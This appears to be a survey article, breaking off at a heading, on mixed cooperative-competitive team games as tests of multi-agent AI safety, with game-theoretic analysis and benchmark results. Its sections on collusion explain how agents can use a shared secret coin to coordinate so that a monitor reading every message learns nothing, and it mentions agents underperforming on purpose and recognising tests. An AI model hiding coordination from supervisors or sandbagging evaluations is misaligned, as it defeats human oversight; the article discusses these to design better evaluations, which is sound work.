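# Mixed cooperative and competitive team games as tests of multi-agent AI safety

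## What a team game is and what a safety test asks of it

A team game groups its players into teams, gives teammates a shared outcome and sets the teams against one another. Football is one example. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes another, a game of hide-and-seek used to train AI agents. One to three hiders and one to three seekers move around a simulated play area with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders get a head start. After that, at every time step, each hider scores +1 if no seeker can see any hider and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers score the reverse. A well-hidden player therefore still loses points when a seeker can see a teammate.

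Researchers have trained and compared AI agents in games of this kind for about a decade. The games are relevant to AI safety because companies and individuals now deploy AI agents that interact while working for people whose interests partly agree and partly conflict. A game with allies and opponents looks like a small version of that situation and is far easier to study. Researchers don't yet know how much they can infer from such games about deployed agents, and the answer depends first on whose interests conflict with whose.

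### Shared, opposed and mixed interests

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts interactions by how the parties' payoffs move together. In a common-interest game, anything that benefits one agent benefits them all. In a game of pure conflict, any gain for one agent is a loss for the other. The usual formal version is a zero-sum game, such as chess, where the payoffs always add up to zero. Everything in between is a mixed-motive setting, in which the parties share some interests and conflict on others. For example, a buyer and a seller both want a deal but disagree about the price.

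Two agents have a common interest only if they rank every outcome identically. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) notes that two agents who want the same prize do not have a common interest if only one can have it. Human teammates rarely rank every outcome identically, since each may also want to score the winning goal, but a programmer can give two AI agents exactly the same reward.

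A typical team game is a zero-sum contest between two teams, with pure common interest inside each team. Dafoe and colleagues describe hide-and-seek, Capture the Flag and the video game Dota 2 in this way. Researchers often call such games "mixed cooperative-competitive", but the label can mislead because only the game as a whole is mixed. Any two players are either wholly allied or wholly opposed, so no pair has mixed motives towards each other. Hammond and colleagues use "team game" differently, for common-interest games that need no opposing side.

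Mixed motives seem to be the normal case outside games. Dafoe and colleagues cite a catalogue of the 144 distinct games that two players with two options each can face, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. The catalogue doesn't measure how often each game occurs in real life, but *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the same judgement about the real world. It concludes that getting better at zero-sum games is unlikely to lead to AI systems that reach mutually beneficial outcomes.

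### Fixed teams, hidden roles and chosen alliances

In a fixed-team game, the rules set the teams at the start, and one team's gain is the other's loss. Players usually know who is on which team. In hide-and-seek, for example, each agent's observations include every other agent's team. Teammates still have plenty to coordinate, but *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) observes that players in fixed teams never face the problem of forming a team. They also have no reason to doubt an ally.

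In a hidden-role game, some players do not know who is on their team. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give Mafia as an example in *Hidden-Role Games*. A minority of players, the mafiosi, know one another, while the majority, the villagers, do not know anyone else's role. Each night the mafiosi confer in private and eliminate a villager, and each day all the players vote to eliminate a suspect, until one team is gone. As in football, the teams are fixed and the game is zero-sum between them, but communication is harder. Villagers want to share information with teammates and keep it from the mafiosi, but they cannot tell the two apart, because mafiosi survive by passing for villagers. Carminati and colleagues see the same structure in a computer network where an attacker controls some of the machines and the rest must keep working together without knowing which ones are compromised.

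Players may also have to make their own alliances. Hughes and colleagues analyse a small case in which three players each pick one of two actions. If all three match, each takes a third of the prize. If one differs, that player gets nothing and the other two take half each. Suppose all three have been matching and one player keeps repeating the same action. The other two can raise their shares from a third to a half if they both switch. But a player who switches alone gets nothing, and no rule holds the two to an agreement, so each needs to trust the other to switch.

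### A short history

Team games entered modern AI research through reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial, error and reward, well before language models could act as agents. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) tested a training method in a set of small two-dimensional worlds that became known as the particle environments. In one game, called "physical deception", several cooperating agents know which landmark is the target and a lone adversary does not. The team earns more when any member is near the target and less when the adversary is near it, so deceiving the adversary raises the team's reward. Agents trained with the new method learned to spread out over all the landmarks so that their positions didn't reveal the target. With two landmarks, they did this about 94% of the time.

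Larger games followed quickly. For *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained a population of 30 agents on Capture the Flag, with changing teammates and opponents. A pair of these agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of experienced human players. In hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues saw six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy appear, including one that surprised them, in which seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported that OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions at Dota 2, a game for two teams of five. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting as wins the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned.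 All five of its players were copies of one network, which had learned by self-play, meaning that it played against itself and its own earlier versions. Cross-play, in which an agent plays with partners that someone else has built or trained, is a harder test of teamwork. Of these projects, Capture the Flag came closest to it, because its agents also played alongside humans they had never met.

None of these projects set out to test safety. They used games because the rules are known, the outcome is clear and games are easy to repeat. Hughes and colleagues say two-player zero-sum games are attractive partly because they provide an unambiguous measure of performance. Dafoe and colleagues add that such games are mathematically tractable, with strategies that guarantee a certain result whatever the opponent does. Baker and colleagues relied on repetition, needing about 380 million rounds of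 hide-and-seek before the box-riding appeared. The convenience of games probably skewed what the field studied. Using keywords as a rough guide to each paper's subject, Dafoe and colleagues found that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers gave around 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics papers.

More recent games use language-model agents as players. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a harness, or scaffold, which is the software that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) surveys groups of these agents that write software together, compete in board games and auctions, or negotiate in variants of the alliance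 game Diplomacy. The change matters for safety testing because a hide-and-seek agent learned nearly everything it did from the score, while a language model already has tendencies from earlier training on other material, which researchers can observe in the game.

### What a safety evaluator needs besides a score

A leaderboard ranks players by how often they win, which measures capability, or what a system can do when it tries. Safety evaluators also need to know its propensities, or what it tends to do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) give the example of a model that can explain how to make a bioweapon but refuses to. *PropensityBench* (2025), which examined what models would do if given dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely decoupled from safety propensity, so a higher rank on a leaderboard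 is weak evidence of better behavior. The European Union's AI Code of Practice also suggests that evaluators consider propensities, according to *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026).

Propensities need a different kind of scale. More skill is never a handicap, whereas too much or too little of a tendency can both cause failure. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use the choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average; a reckless agent takes the long shot and an overcautious one takes the $10. They model the chance of success as a hill:

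P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the agent's tendency, l and u are the lower and upper edges of the band that suits the task, a sets how steep the sides are, and σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. If too much of the quality can never hurt, the second factor drops out, leaving the ordinary curve for capability. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. The researchers used prompts to induce simple tendencies, such as risk aversion, so the result shows that the method works more than it shows how models behave without such prompts.

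In that experiment, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues deliberately made their questions easy, so that a wrong answer would reveal a tendency rather than a lack of skill. Most team games, however, are hard. When an agent in Dota 2 leaves a teammate to die, it may have put its own survival first or misread the map, and the final score doesn't show which. An evaluator who wants to learn about loyalty would do better to look at moments when the loyal move is obvious and puts the agent at a slight disadvantage.

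Safety evaluation also covers how an agent treats people who are not playing, such as neighbours, customers and bystanders. A match between two teams in a closed arena includes no such people, so it can't show how the agent would treat them. Averages also matter less in a safety test than in a game. Behaving acceptably 99% of the time may be alarming if the remaining 1% includes something severe, even though a 99% win rate would be excellent.

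The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes unsafe propensities as tendencies that emerge without explicit teaching and conflict with a model's intended use. A model that lies when playing a mafioso in Mafia is following the rules of the game, so its lies are evidence of skill. Lies to a teammate, or in a game where lying brings no advantage, would be much better evidence of a propensity to deceive.

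### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of multi-agent systems into three kinds, according to the agents' goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals. They demonstrated it with two language models, one trained on American rules for making way for an ambulance (pull over to the right) and one on Indian rules (pull over to the left). Either rule works when all drivers follow it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now outdated. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating.

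They are less optimistic about the other failures, which greater capability may make worse. They use "conflict" to mean a failure to cooperate because goals differ. It covers any mixed-motive outcome, violent or not, that leaves someone worse off than necessary without benefiting anyone else. Their everyday example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The assistant faithfully serves its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, but if everyone has such an assistant, nobody can get a table and the restaurants stand half empty.

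Collusion is unwanted cooperation, typically in secret and at someone else's expense. Many German petrol stations adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017, and Hammond and colleagues cite studies that found the stations' margins rose afterwards. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an algorithm can learn that keeping prices high is profitable. An evaluator who measured only how well the sellers' systems worked together would call this a success, but one who also counted the cost to drivers would call it a failure.

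A fixed-team game can show miscoordination directly when teammates get in each other's way. It is a poor test of conflict in this sense, because two teams with exactly opposed payoffs have no better joint outcome that they could fail to reach. It is also a poor test of collusion, because it usually has no third party to exploit. Games in which players choose their own alliances come closer to testing both conflict and collusion.

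### Two kinds of validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is said to measure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young use a standard example from psychology, that people whose questionnaire answers indicate extraversion should also behave like extraverts. AI benchmarks can lack this validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models and found that accuracy on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other tests of bias, so BBQ may actually measure reasoning. A "teamwork" score from a video game could have the same problem, since quick reactions and good navigation also win matches.

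A test has external validity if its results hold outside the conditions of the test. A game might measure cooperation between two agents accurately and still be a bad guide to how they would cooperate in an office. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) discusses this as ecological validity (a test's relevance to real-world settings) and predictive validity (how well its results predict later performance).

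Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young break the problem down further for AI agents. Extending a test result to deployment assumes that the behaviour stays the same when the scaffold changes, with new tools, memory and streams of input, and when the situation changes. They are criticising questionnaires, in which a model only describes what it would do, and they call their evidence preliminary. Part of the criticism doesn't apply to games, because the agent has to act over many turns and deal with the consequences. Games still depend on the assumption about situations, which evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested or is in a simulation, could undermine. In most team games the model hardly needs to work this out, because the instructions state that it is playing a game.

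## What the payoffs of a team game can and cannot reveal

The payoffs of a game limit what an evaluator can learn from it, however carefully they run the test. If an agent never gets a chance to compromise, the test can't show whether it would. For fixed-team games, an evaluator can work out which chances the agents get with a few lines of algebra.

### Every pair is either allied or opposed

Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, define a two-team zero-sum game by two conditions. Call the teams A and B, and let u stand for a player's payoff at the end of the game. Then, for every way the game can end:

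u(i) = u(j) whenever players i and j are on the same team

sum of u over team A = −(sum of u over team B)

Suppose team A has a members and team B has b. Teammates have the same payoff, so each sum is one member's payoff times the size of the team. Writing u(A) and u(B) for the payoff of one member of each team, this gives a × u(A) = −b × u(B), or

u(B) = −(a/b) × u(A)

In a game of three against one, the lone player loses 3 whenever each of the three gains 1. The ratio of team sizes, a/b, only changes the units of the payoffs. Members of team A and team B have opposite preferences over both gambles and certain outcomes.

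Two opponents therefore have no compromise that would leave both better off, and anything a player does to spare an opponent hurts the player's own team. An agent that plays to win will look ruthless towards its rivals even if it would be reasonable in a business negotiation, so its play doesn't distinguish it from an agent that would be ruthless there too.

An agent can ignore the payoffs. A language model that offers the other team a truce during a zero-sum match may be showing a real tendency to cooperate, or it may have misunderstood the rules. Either way, the truce can only hurt its score, so an evaluator would have to read the transcript to notice the offer.

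Real competition is rarely purely zero-sum. In *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, Schulman and Vazirani (2019) have firms and biological species in mind as the teams. They accept that competition between firms need not be zero-sum, but study the zero-sum case because it is the most basic and often a fair approximation. The approximation leaves out a lot that matters for safety. For example, it excludes cases where two rival firms can both gain, whether from a common technical standard, which is good for their customers, or from a price-fixing agreement, which isn't.

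### What a team can guarantee

If a fixed-team game can't test how agents treat their rivals, it may still test how well teammates work together. Game theorists have a standard for this. Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied a team facing a single adversary. As Iimura (2024) explains in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, the teammates can talk before the game but not during it, and any random choices they make must be independent of each other. For each combination of team strategies x, they consider the adversary's most damaging reply y. They then choose the combination whose worst case is best:

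max over x of ( min over y of u(x, y) )

The result is the highest payoff the team can guarantee under these conditions. Von Stengel and Koller proved that a combination of strategies that guarantees this payoff is always part of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They also proved that no other Nash equilibrium is better for the team.

The extra requirement is necessary because a team can score badly in an ordinary Nash equilibrium even though each member is responding sensibly to the others. For example, two defenders may each be right to guard the left door as long as the other does, but both would do better if they moved to the right door together. Carminati and colleagues make this point in general terms, and *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) adds that the worst equilibrium can give the team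 a far lower payoff than the team-maxmin equilibrium.

*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) compares teams that can't coordinate, teams that can agree on a joint plan beforehand, and teams that can also communicate during play. More communication never lowers the payoff a team can guarantee, and it can raise it a lot. In one example, the adversary picks an action, a "spy" on the team sees it, and a teammate has to pick the same one. With two possible actions, the team always wins if the spy can tell the teammate what it saw, but wins only half the time if they can only plan beforehand.

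*Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) illustrates planning ahead with envelopes. The teammates write several joint plans, seal each in an envelope and pick one at random just before the game. The adversary may know every plan and how likely the team is to pick it, but doesn't know which one the team picked.

### A secret coin doubles the team's chances

A very small game shows how much the secrecy is worth. Two teammates and an adversary each pick 0 or 1 at the same moment. The team wins if the teammates match each other and differ from the adversary. (Farina analyses the same game with the adversary's labels swapped.)

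Suppose first that the teammates randomise independently, one picking 1 with probability p and the other with probability q. If the adversary picks 0, the team wins when both teammates pick 1, which has probability pq. If the adversary picks 1, the team wins with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). An adversary who knows p and q will choose whichever number is smaller. Multiplying the two gives

pq × (1 − p)(1 − q) = p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)

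Both p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) are at most 1/4, so their product is at most 1/16. If two numbers have a product of at most 1/16, the smaller is at most 1/4. The team therefore can't guarantee more than 1/4, which it gets if each teammate tosses a fair coin. But with fair coins the teammates fail to match half the time, and then they lose whatever the adversary does.

If the teammates share a coin flip that the adversary can't see, they can both pick 1 on heads and both pick 0 on tails. They then always match each other, and the adversary can only guess their choice, so the team wins half the time. No plan guarantees more, because an adversary who picks at random will match a coordinated pair half the time.

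If the adversary can see the shared coin before choosing, the gain disappears. Teammates who follow the coin lose every time, since the adversary follows it too. Using the coin to change the odds of their separate choices doesn't help either. Once everyone has seen the coin, the teammates' remaining randomness is independent, so the limit of 1/4 applies whether the coin landed heads or tails. The visible coin coordinates the teammates just as well as the secret one, so the whole gain comes from hiding the coin from the adversary.

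The gain can be much larger in bigger teams. Celli and Gatti work out a general version in which all the teammates must pick the same action as the adversary. With five teammates and two actions, independent play guarantees 1/32, while a secret coin still guarantees 1/2. These are worst cases, though. In games that Celli and Gatti generated at random, teams lost extremely little by being unable to communicate. Designers would therefore have to check how much secret coordination their benchmark needs.

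The figure of 1/4 also assumes an adversary who has adapted to the team. If the adversary has to commit first to picking 0 or 1 at random, both teammates can pick 1 every time and win half their games without a coin. Schulman and Vazirani measured how much a team can gain by committing last. The advantage is zero when each side has one player. With two teams of five, two actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1, it can be as large as 1.875 out of a possible 2. Beating a scripted opponent that never adapts is therefore weak evidence of coordination under pressure.

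### When teamwork is collusion

Outside a game, people often call this skill collusion. *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues) uses "coordination" and "collusion" for the same mathematics. Its examples include bridge partners, poker players who secretly gang up on one opponent, bidders in an auction where communication is illegal, and swindlers who work together in public. Sellers who quietly keep their prices high need much the same skill. The adversary in the formula could be an opposing bridge player, an auctioneer or a person whose job is to supervise the agents.

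Carminati and colleagues give an example that is especially relevant to supervision. One player learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and may send a single bit that everyone can read. A teammate and an opponent then each guess the secret, and the team wins only if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. An honest message helps both guessers equally, so the teammates toss a coin in private before the game. On heads, the sender sends the true bit. On tails, the sender sends the opposite bit and the teammate reverses it. The teammate is then always right, but the opponent can only guess, even after reading the whole message.

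The coin is in effect an encryption key, so someone who monitored every message between two such agents would learn nothing about the secret. The agents may not need a message to set up the key. Farina points out that teammates can get a shared random choice by feeding a common signal, such as a clock, into a random number generator. This would be easy for two copies of the same program, and it works against an opponent who can see the clock but doesn't know the rule for using it.

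Winning such games shows that a team can hide its coordination from an opponent, but not that it would hide it from customers or supervisors, because the game's rules invite it to. An evaluator could turn the 0-or-1 game into a simple test for hidden coordination by giving two agents no permitted way to share a secret and giving the adversary a long record of their past choices. If the pair keeps winning well over a quarter of its games, the agents may have found an unintended way to coordinate. The adversary has to be good, since even an uncoordinated pair can beat a careless adversary more than a quarter of the time.

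### Individual credit brings mixed motives back

So far, teammates have had identical payoffs. A bonus for the player who scores is enough to bring mixed motives back.

Suppose a player with the ball can pass it or keep it. Passing raises the team's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, but lowers the player's own chance of a bonus from 0.5 to 0.2. Give a win and a bonus one point each, and let the player's payoff put weight w on winning and 1 − w on the bonus:

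passing: 0.6w + 0.2(1 − w)

keeping: 0.4w + 0.5(1 − w)

Passing is better than keeping the ball when 0.2w > 0.3(1 − w), or w > 0.6. At w = 0.5, a player gets 0.40 on average from passing and 0.45 from keeping the ball. At w = 0.8, passing gives 0.52 and keeping gives 0.42. Hao and colleagues use the same kind of weighted sum to describe mixed-motive systems of language-model agents, but their weight is on the private payoff.

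If passing raises the team's chance of winning by g and lowers the player's chance of a bonus by c, the player should pass when the weight w is greater than c/(g + c). A pass that raised the chance of winning only from 0.4 to 0.45 would need a weight of about 0.86. An evaluator can vary w and see at what value an agent starts to pass. An agent that still makes this pass at w = 0.5 is either giving the team more weight than its payoffs do or has miscalculated.

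Zhang (2025), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, shows that unequal payoffs don't cause conflict between teammates if each player's payoff is a fixed positive fraction of the team's. For example, teammates who split a prize 70:30 both want the prize to be as large as possible. Conflicts arise when the players' shares depend on who did what.

Zhang's main example uses the game of chicken. Each of two teammates can concede or dare. If both concede, each gets 6. If only one dares, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both dare, each gets 0. The team's total is highest, at 12, when both concede, but each player could then get 7 instead of 6 by daring, and if both try this, the total falls to 0. Someone who analysed the team as a single player would predict a total of 12 and might see 0. Zhang proves that in games of this type there is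 no limit to how much a team can lose when a plan ignores the differences between the team's incentives and each player's.

A mediator can help by privately telling each teammate what to do. In Zhang's best scheme, half the time the mediator tells both to concede, and the other half it tells just one of them to dare, choosing each equally often. A player told to concede knows that the other may have been told to dare, so disobeying brings no gain on average. The pair averages a total of 10.5, compared with about 9.3 in the best equilibrium without a mediator. This differs from coordinating with the secret coin because, in chicken, the mediator has to give instructions that neither player would gain by disobeying. Farina and colleagues note that teammates who share the benefits need no incentive to follow a joint plan, so following one in a fixed-team game is no evidence that an agent keeps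 agreements when it would gain by breaking them.

Individual credit also changes relations between opponents. Two strikers on opposite sides, each paid a bonus for every goal, would both gain from an open, high-scoring match. They are still rivals over the result, but their shared interest in goals could lead to agreements the organisers would hate, such as one to defend badly.

### A third side, or a change of sides

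Adding a third team has a similar effect, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. Suppose the winning team gets 2 and each losing team gets −1. If team C is about to win, teams A and B can both improve their prospects by stopping it. They then have to agree on who takes which risks, and trust each other not to defect once C has fallen behind. In the three-player game that Hughes and colleagues analysed, two players face the same problem when they try to raise their shares from a third to a half. Players in Diplomacy face this problem throughout the game.

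Zhang proves the stronger result that any two-player game fits inside a three-player zero-sum game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two players always gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Adding a third player who has no choices to make, and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two, makes the game zero-sum but leaves the original players with the same dilemma. Knowing that a game with three or more sides is zero-sum therefore gives an evaluator almost no information about how any two players' interests relate.

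A third side also gives the other two someone to exploit, so the game can test for collusion. When the total payoff is fixed, two sides can make a deal that benefits them both, but no deal can make all three better off. To test whether agents will settle on an outcome that is good for everyone, an evaluator needs a game in which the total can grow.

Changing the teams between matches might seem to be another way to encourage restraint, since today's opponent could be tomorrow's teammate. It works less well than one might expect. Suppose a rough tackle raises the tackler's chance of winning today by 0.1 and injures an opponent. In the next match, the injury lowers the chances of whichever team the injured player is on by 0.3, and raises the other team's by the same amount. If r is the probability that the two players are then teammates, the tackle is worth

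0.1 + 0.3(1 − r) − 0.3r = 0.4 − 0.6r

Holding back is the better choice only if r is greater than 2/3. When ten players are split at random into two teams of five, any two of them are teammates with probability 4/9, so random reshuffling leaves the tackle worthwhile. This would be true even without the immediate gain of 0.1, because an opponent is slightly more likely to be an opponent than a teammate next time. Letting players choose their teammates could do more to discourage the tackle, because a player known for injuring people may then struggle to find a team, a disadvantage that the formula leaves out.

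### Unable or unwilling

Even in a game with the right payoffs, a failure to cooperate is hard to interpret. An agent that keeps the ball when it should have passed may have wanted the bonus, or it may not have noticed that its teammate was free. The remedy depends on the cause, because better training in the game might teach an agent to notice its teammates but could make a selfish agent more effective.

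The usual scientific answer is a control, which here is a second game with the same moves, information and partner, but with one payoff that all the players share. In the passing example, the evaluator would set w to 1 and run the same situations again, with the opposing side following a fixed script in both versions. Zhang uses a similar construction, a "homogenized" game in which each teammate gets the average of the team's payoffs, to show what goes wrong when theorists ignore differences between teammates. For an evaluator, the comparison between the two games is the useful part.

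| With a shared payoff | With an individual bonus | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Able to cooperate, and willing to at this price |
| Passes | Keeps the ball | Able to cooperate, but the bonus changed its choice |
| Keeps the ball | Keeps the ball | Unable to cooperate, or holding back in both games |
| Keeps the ball | Passes | Misread the payoffs, or the games differ in some other way |

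Real results would be rates. An agent might make the useful pass in 90% of cases in the control and 30% with the bonus. Lack of skill can't explain the 60-point drop, because only the payoffs changed. If the rates were 35% and 30%, the bonus would have made little difference, and the evaluator should look for a problem with perception or planning.

The meaning of a drop in passing depends on w. At w = 0.5 the payoffs favour keeping the ball, so an agent that keeps it is following its incentives, and calling it uncooperative would reflect the designer's choice of w as much as the agent's behaviour. At w = 0.8 passing is better for both the agent and the team. An agent that passes in the control but not at 0.8 either gives its bonus more weight than its instructions do or fails to work out the trade-off. The evaluator can check by offering the agent the two gambles directly, with no ball or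 teammate.

Distrust is harder to rule out. The control version of chicken, in which the players share the payoffs equally, is easy because conceding is the better choice whatever the other player does. In the original game, each player must also predict the other. Two agents may play the control perfectly and still crash in the original because each wrongly expected the other to concede, even if neither is especially selfish. The evaluator can remove the guesswork by using a scripted partner and announcing its next move in advance. An agent that knows its partner will dare gets 2 by conceding and nothing by daring, so neither greed nor distrust gives it a reason to dare.

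With language models, differences in wording could also distort the comparison. If a model is told that it is "part of a team" in one version and "competing for a bonus" in the other, the words themselves may suggest how to behave. Using the same text in both games and changing only the payoffs would be safer.

An agent that passes well in the control, where payoffs are shared, has shown that it can pass, but one that passes badly may be either incapable or underperforming on purpose. Changing the payoffs won't expose an agent that holds back in both games. Two capable agents can also fail together because they learned different conventions, like the two defenders at the wrong door. To check for this, the evaluator has to pair each agent with other partners.

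## Team-against-team tournaments and what their scores measure

A tournament pairs each agent with many partners and opponents, then ranks the agents by their results. Word games are a popular choice for language models, which can play them through text alone. The rankings measure several things at once, and how much each one counts depends on details that leaderboards rarely show, such as how the software handles illegal moves.

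### Codenames: a clue for a teammate

In Codenames, two teams race to find their own words on a board of 25. The starting team has nine words and the other has eight. Seven words belong to neither team, and one is the "assassin". On each team, only the spymaster knows which word is which. The spymaster gives a one-word clue and a number, such as "metal, 3". The clue may not contain any word on the board. A teammate, the operative, then picks words that seem to fit. A wrong pick ends the turn, and picking the assassin loses the game.

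A good clue suggests several of the team's words and none of the others, so the spymaster has to predict how the operative will understand it. The opponents hear the clue too, but they are looking for different words, so the spymaster has little reason to hide its meaning from them.

Hakimov, Pfennigschmidt and Schlangen (2025), in *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames*, had language models play both roles on one team against a simple program that found one of its own words each turn. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, winning 49.2% of its games. On sets of only ten boards each, it won 70% of games without an assassin and 20% of games with five.

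Each model's rank depended on its win rate in completed games multiplied by the share of games it completed. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest win rate in completed games, at 53.2%, but the software aborted about 15% of its games because its answers broke the required format. That dropped it to a tie for third place. The models are outdated now, but larger tournaments have the same problem, because their scores also combine skill at the game with skill at following instructions.

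### Decrypto: a hint that an opponent must not understand

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts a board game about secret messages for three players. Alice and Bob play as a team against Eve. They share four numbered keywords that Eve can't see, for example 1 star, 2 jazz, 3 thunder and 4 plane. Each round, Alice draws a code of three different digits, say 2-3-4, and gives one public hint per digit, such as "bass, Zeus, takeoff". Bob and Eve each guess the code, and then everyone sees it. Eve wins if Bob guesses wrong twice or she guesses right twice. Alice and Bob win if they last eight rounds.

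In the first round Eve can only guess at random, with a 1 in 24 chance of being right. In later rounds she knows which digit each earlier hint referred to. If the hints for 3 have been "lightning" and "Zeus", she can connect a new hint about storms to 3 without knowing the keyword. The keywords work like the secret coin that two teammates share in the 0-or-1 game, except that Alice reveals some of the secret every time she uses it.

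Playing well takes theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and intend. Lupu and colleagues formalise this by giving a set of hints the value

β × log(chance that a literal-minded listener finds the code) + ε × log(1 − chance that Eve finds it)

where β is the importance of avoiding a misunderstanding this round and ε the importance of avoiding an interception. Bob can use the fact that Alice is weighing both. Suppose the hints are "fusion, Zeus, pilot". "Fusion" could mean star, because stars run on nuclear fusion, or jazz, because jazz fusion is a style of music. If earlier hints for jazz were also about music, Eve will probably pick jazz. Say she would guess 2-3-4 with probability 0.6 and 1-3-4 with probability 0.1. With both weights at 1, and an Alice who chooses hints in proportion to how well they work, Bob should favour star by odds of 0.9 to 0.4, or about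 69%. If Alice had meant jazz, she would have been more likely to avoid a hint that gave it away. To reason like this, Bob needs a view of what Alice thinks Eve thinks.

A high score is mixed news for safety, since colluding agents would need the same skill. A single win rate also doesn't show which half of the task an agent is good at. *SNEAK* (2026), a test built on a similar game, scores the halves separately. One model plays an ally who knows the secret word and estimates how likely the message was, which measures the message's usefulness. Another plays an outsider who tries to pick the secret word from a list, which measures how much the message leaks. An evaluator worried about confidentiality would look mainly at the leak score.

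### What Decrypto found

Lupu and colleagues compared language models with two simple programs based on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts are close together. A program playing Alice picks hints from the 16 nouns closest to a keyword, and one playing Bob matches each hint to the closest keyword. Bob never misinterprets Alice's hints when both use the same embeddings. These programs beat every language-model team in the test.

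The advantage depended on both partners using the same embeddings. The 50th closest noun to "fire" in one set of embeddings was "oil", which wasn't among the closest 1,000 in the other. When the programs had different embeddings and Alice chose from a wide range of hints, most games ended in misunderstandings.

To compare models with people, Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which pairs of people played against Llama 3.1-70B. The people won four. The researchers then replayed the games with a model in Bob's seat, giving it the hints that the human Alice had given. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won about 17% of these games, no other model won more than 7%, and the embedding programs won none. With one of the embedding programs in Eve's seat, however, the humans won only two games in ten, the same as against Claude and DeepSeek-R1. Ten games by volunteers are too few for a precise comparison, but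 they show that a program that doesn't model other minds can match strong models on win rate, so winning is weak evidence of theory of mind. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues for measuring theory-of-mind reasoning directly.

Lupu and colleagues adapted two experiments from developmental psychology to Decrypto. In the first, a child finds pencils in a sweet box and then has to say what they had expected to find. In the Decrypto version, the researchers asked a model playing Eve, the eavesdropper, to guess the keywords. They then separately told it the answer and asked what it had thought before, and what a second eavesdropper would have thought. Most models passed a lenient version, in which any answer except the true keywords counted. No model scored above 10% on a strict version, in which the answer had to match Eve's original guess. The strict version may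 be too harsh, since the model had to reproduce four guesses that it couldn't look up.

The second experiment is more convincing. After Alice had given her hints, the researchers asked her to predict Eve's guess. Eve found the code about 52% of the time, but every model except the older Llama 3.1-70B predicted that she would find it on nearly every turn. The models predicted this even in the first round, when Eve had no evidence to use, and even when the prompt stressed that she didn't know the keywords. A model acting on this prediction should have chosen different hints. At work, an agent that assumes everyone knows what it knows might leave out something a colleague needs.

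These 2025 results are old, but *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still relies on them, including the surprising finding that reasoning models did worse. The 2026 conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* limits its claim that models trail humans and simple programs to "key game metrics".

Results on other tests suggest that newer models have improved a lot. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports scores above 60 for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on a measure that requires a model to answer every question about a scenario correctly. The best score in 2023 was 12.3, and humans score 87.5. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that reasoning makes models more robust on psychological tests, contrary to the trend in Decrypto. Answering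 questions about beliefs is a different task from choosing hints with those beliefs in mind, so these results don't show whether the gap in Decrypto has closed.

### The MindGames competition

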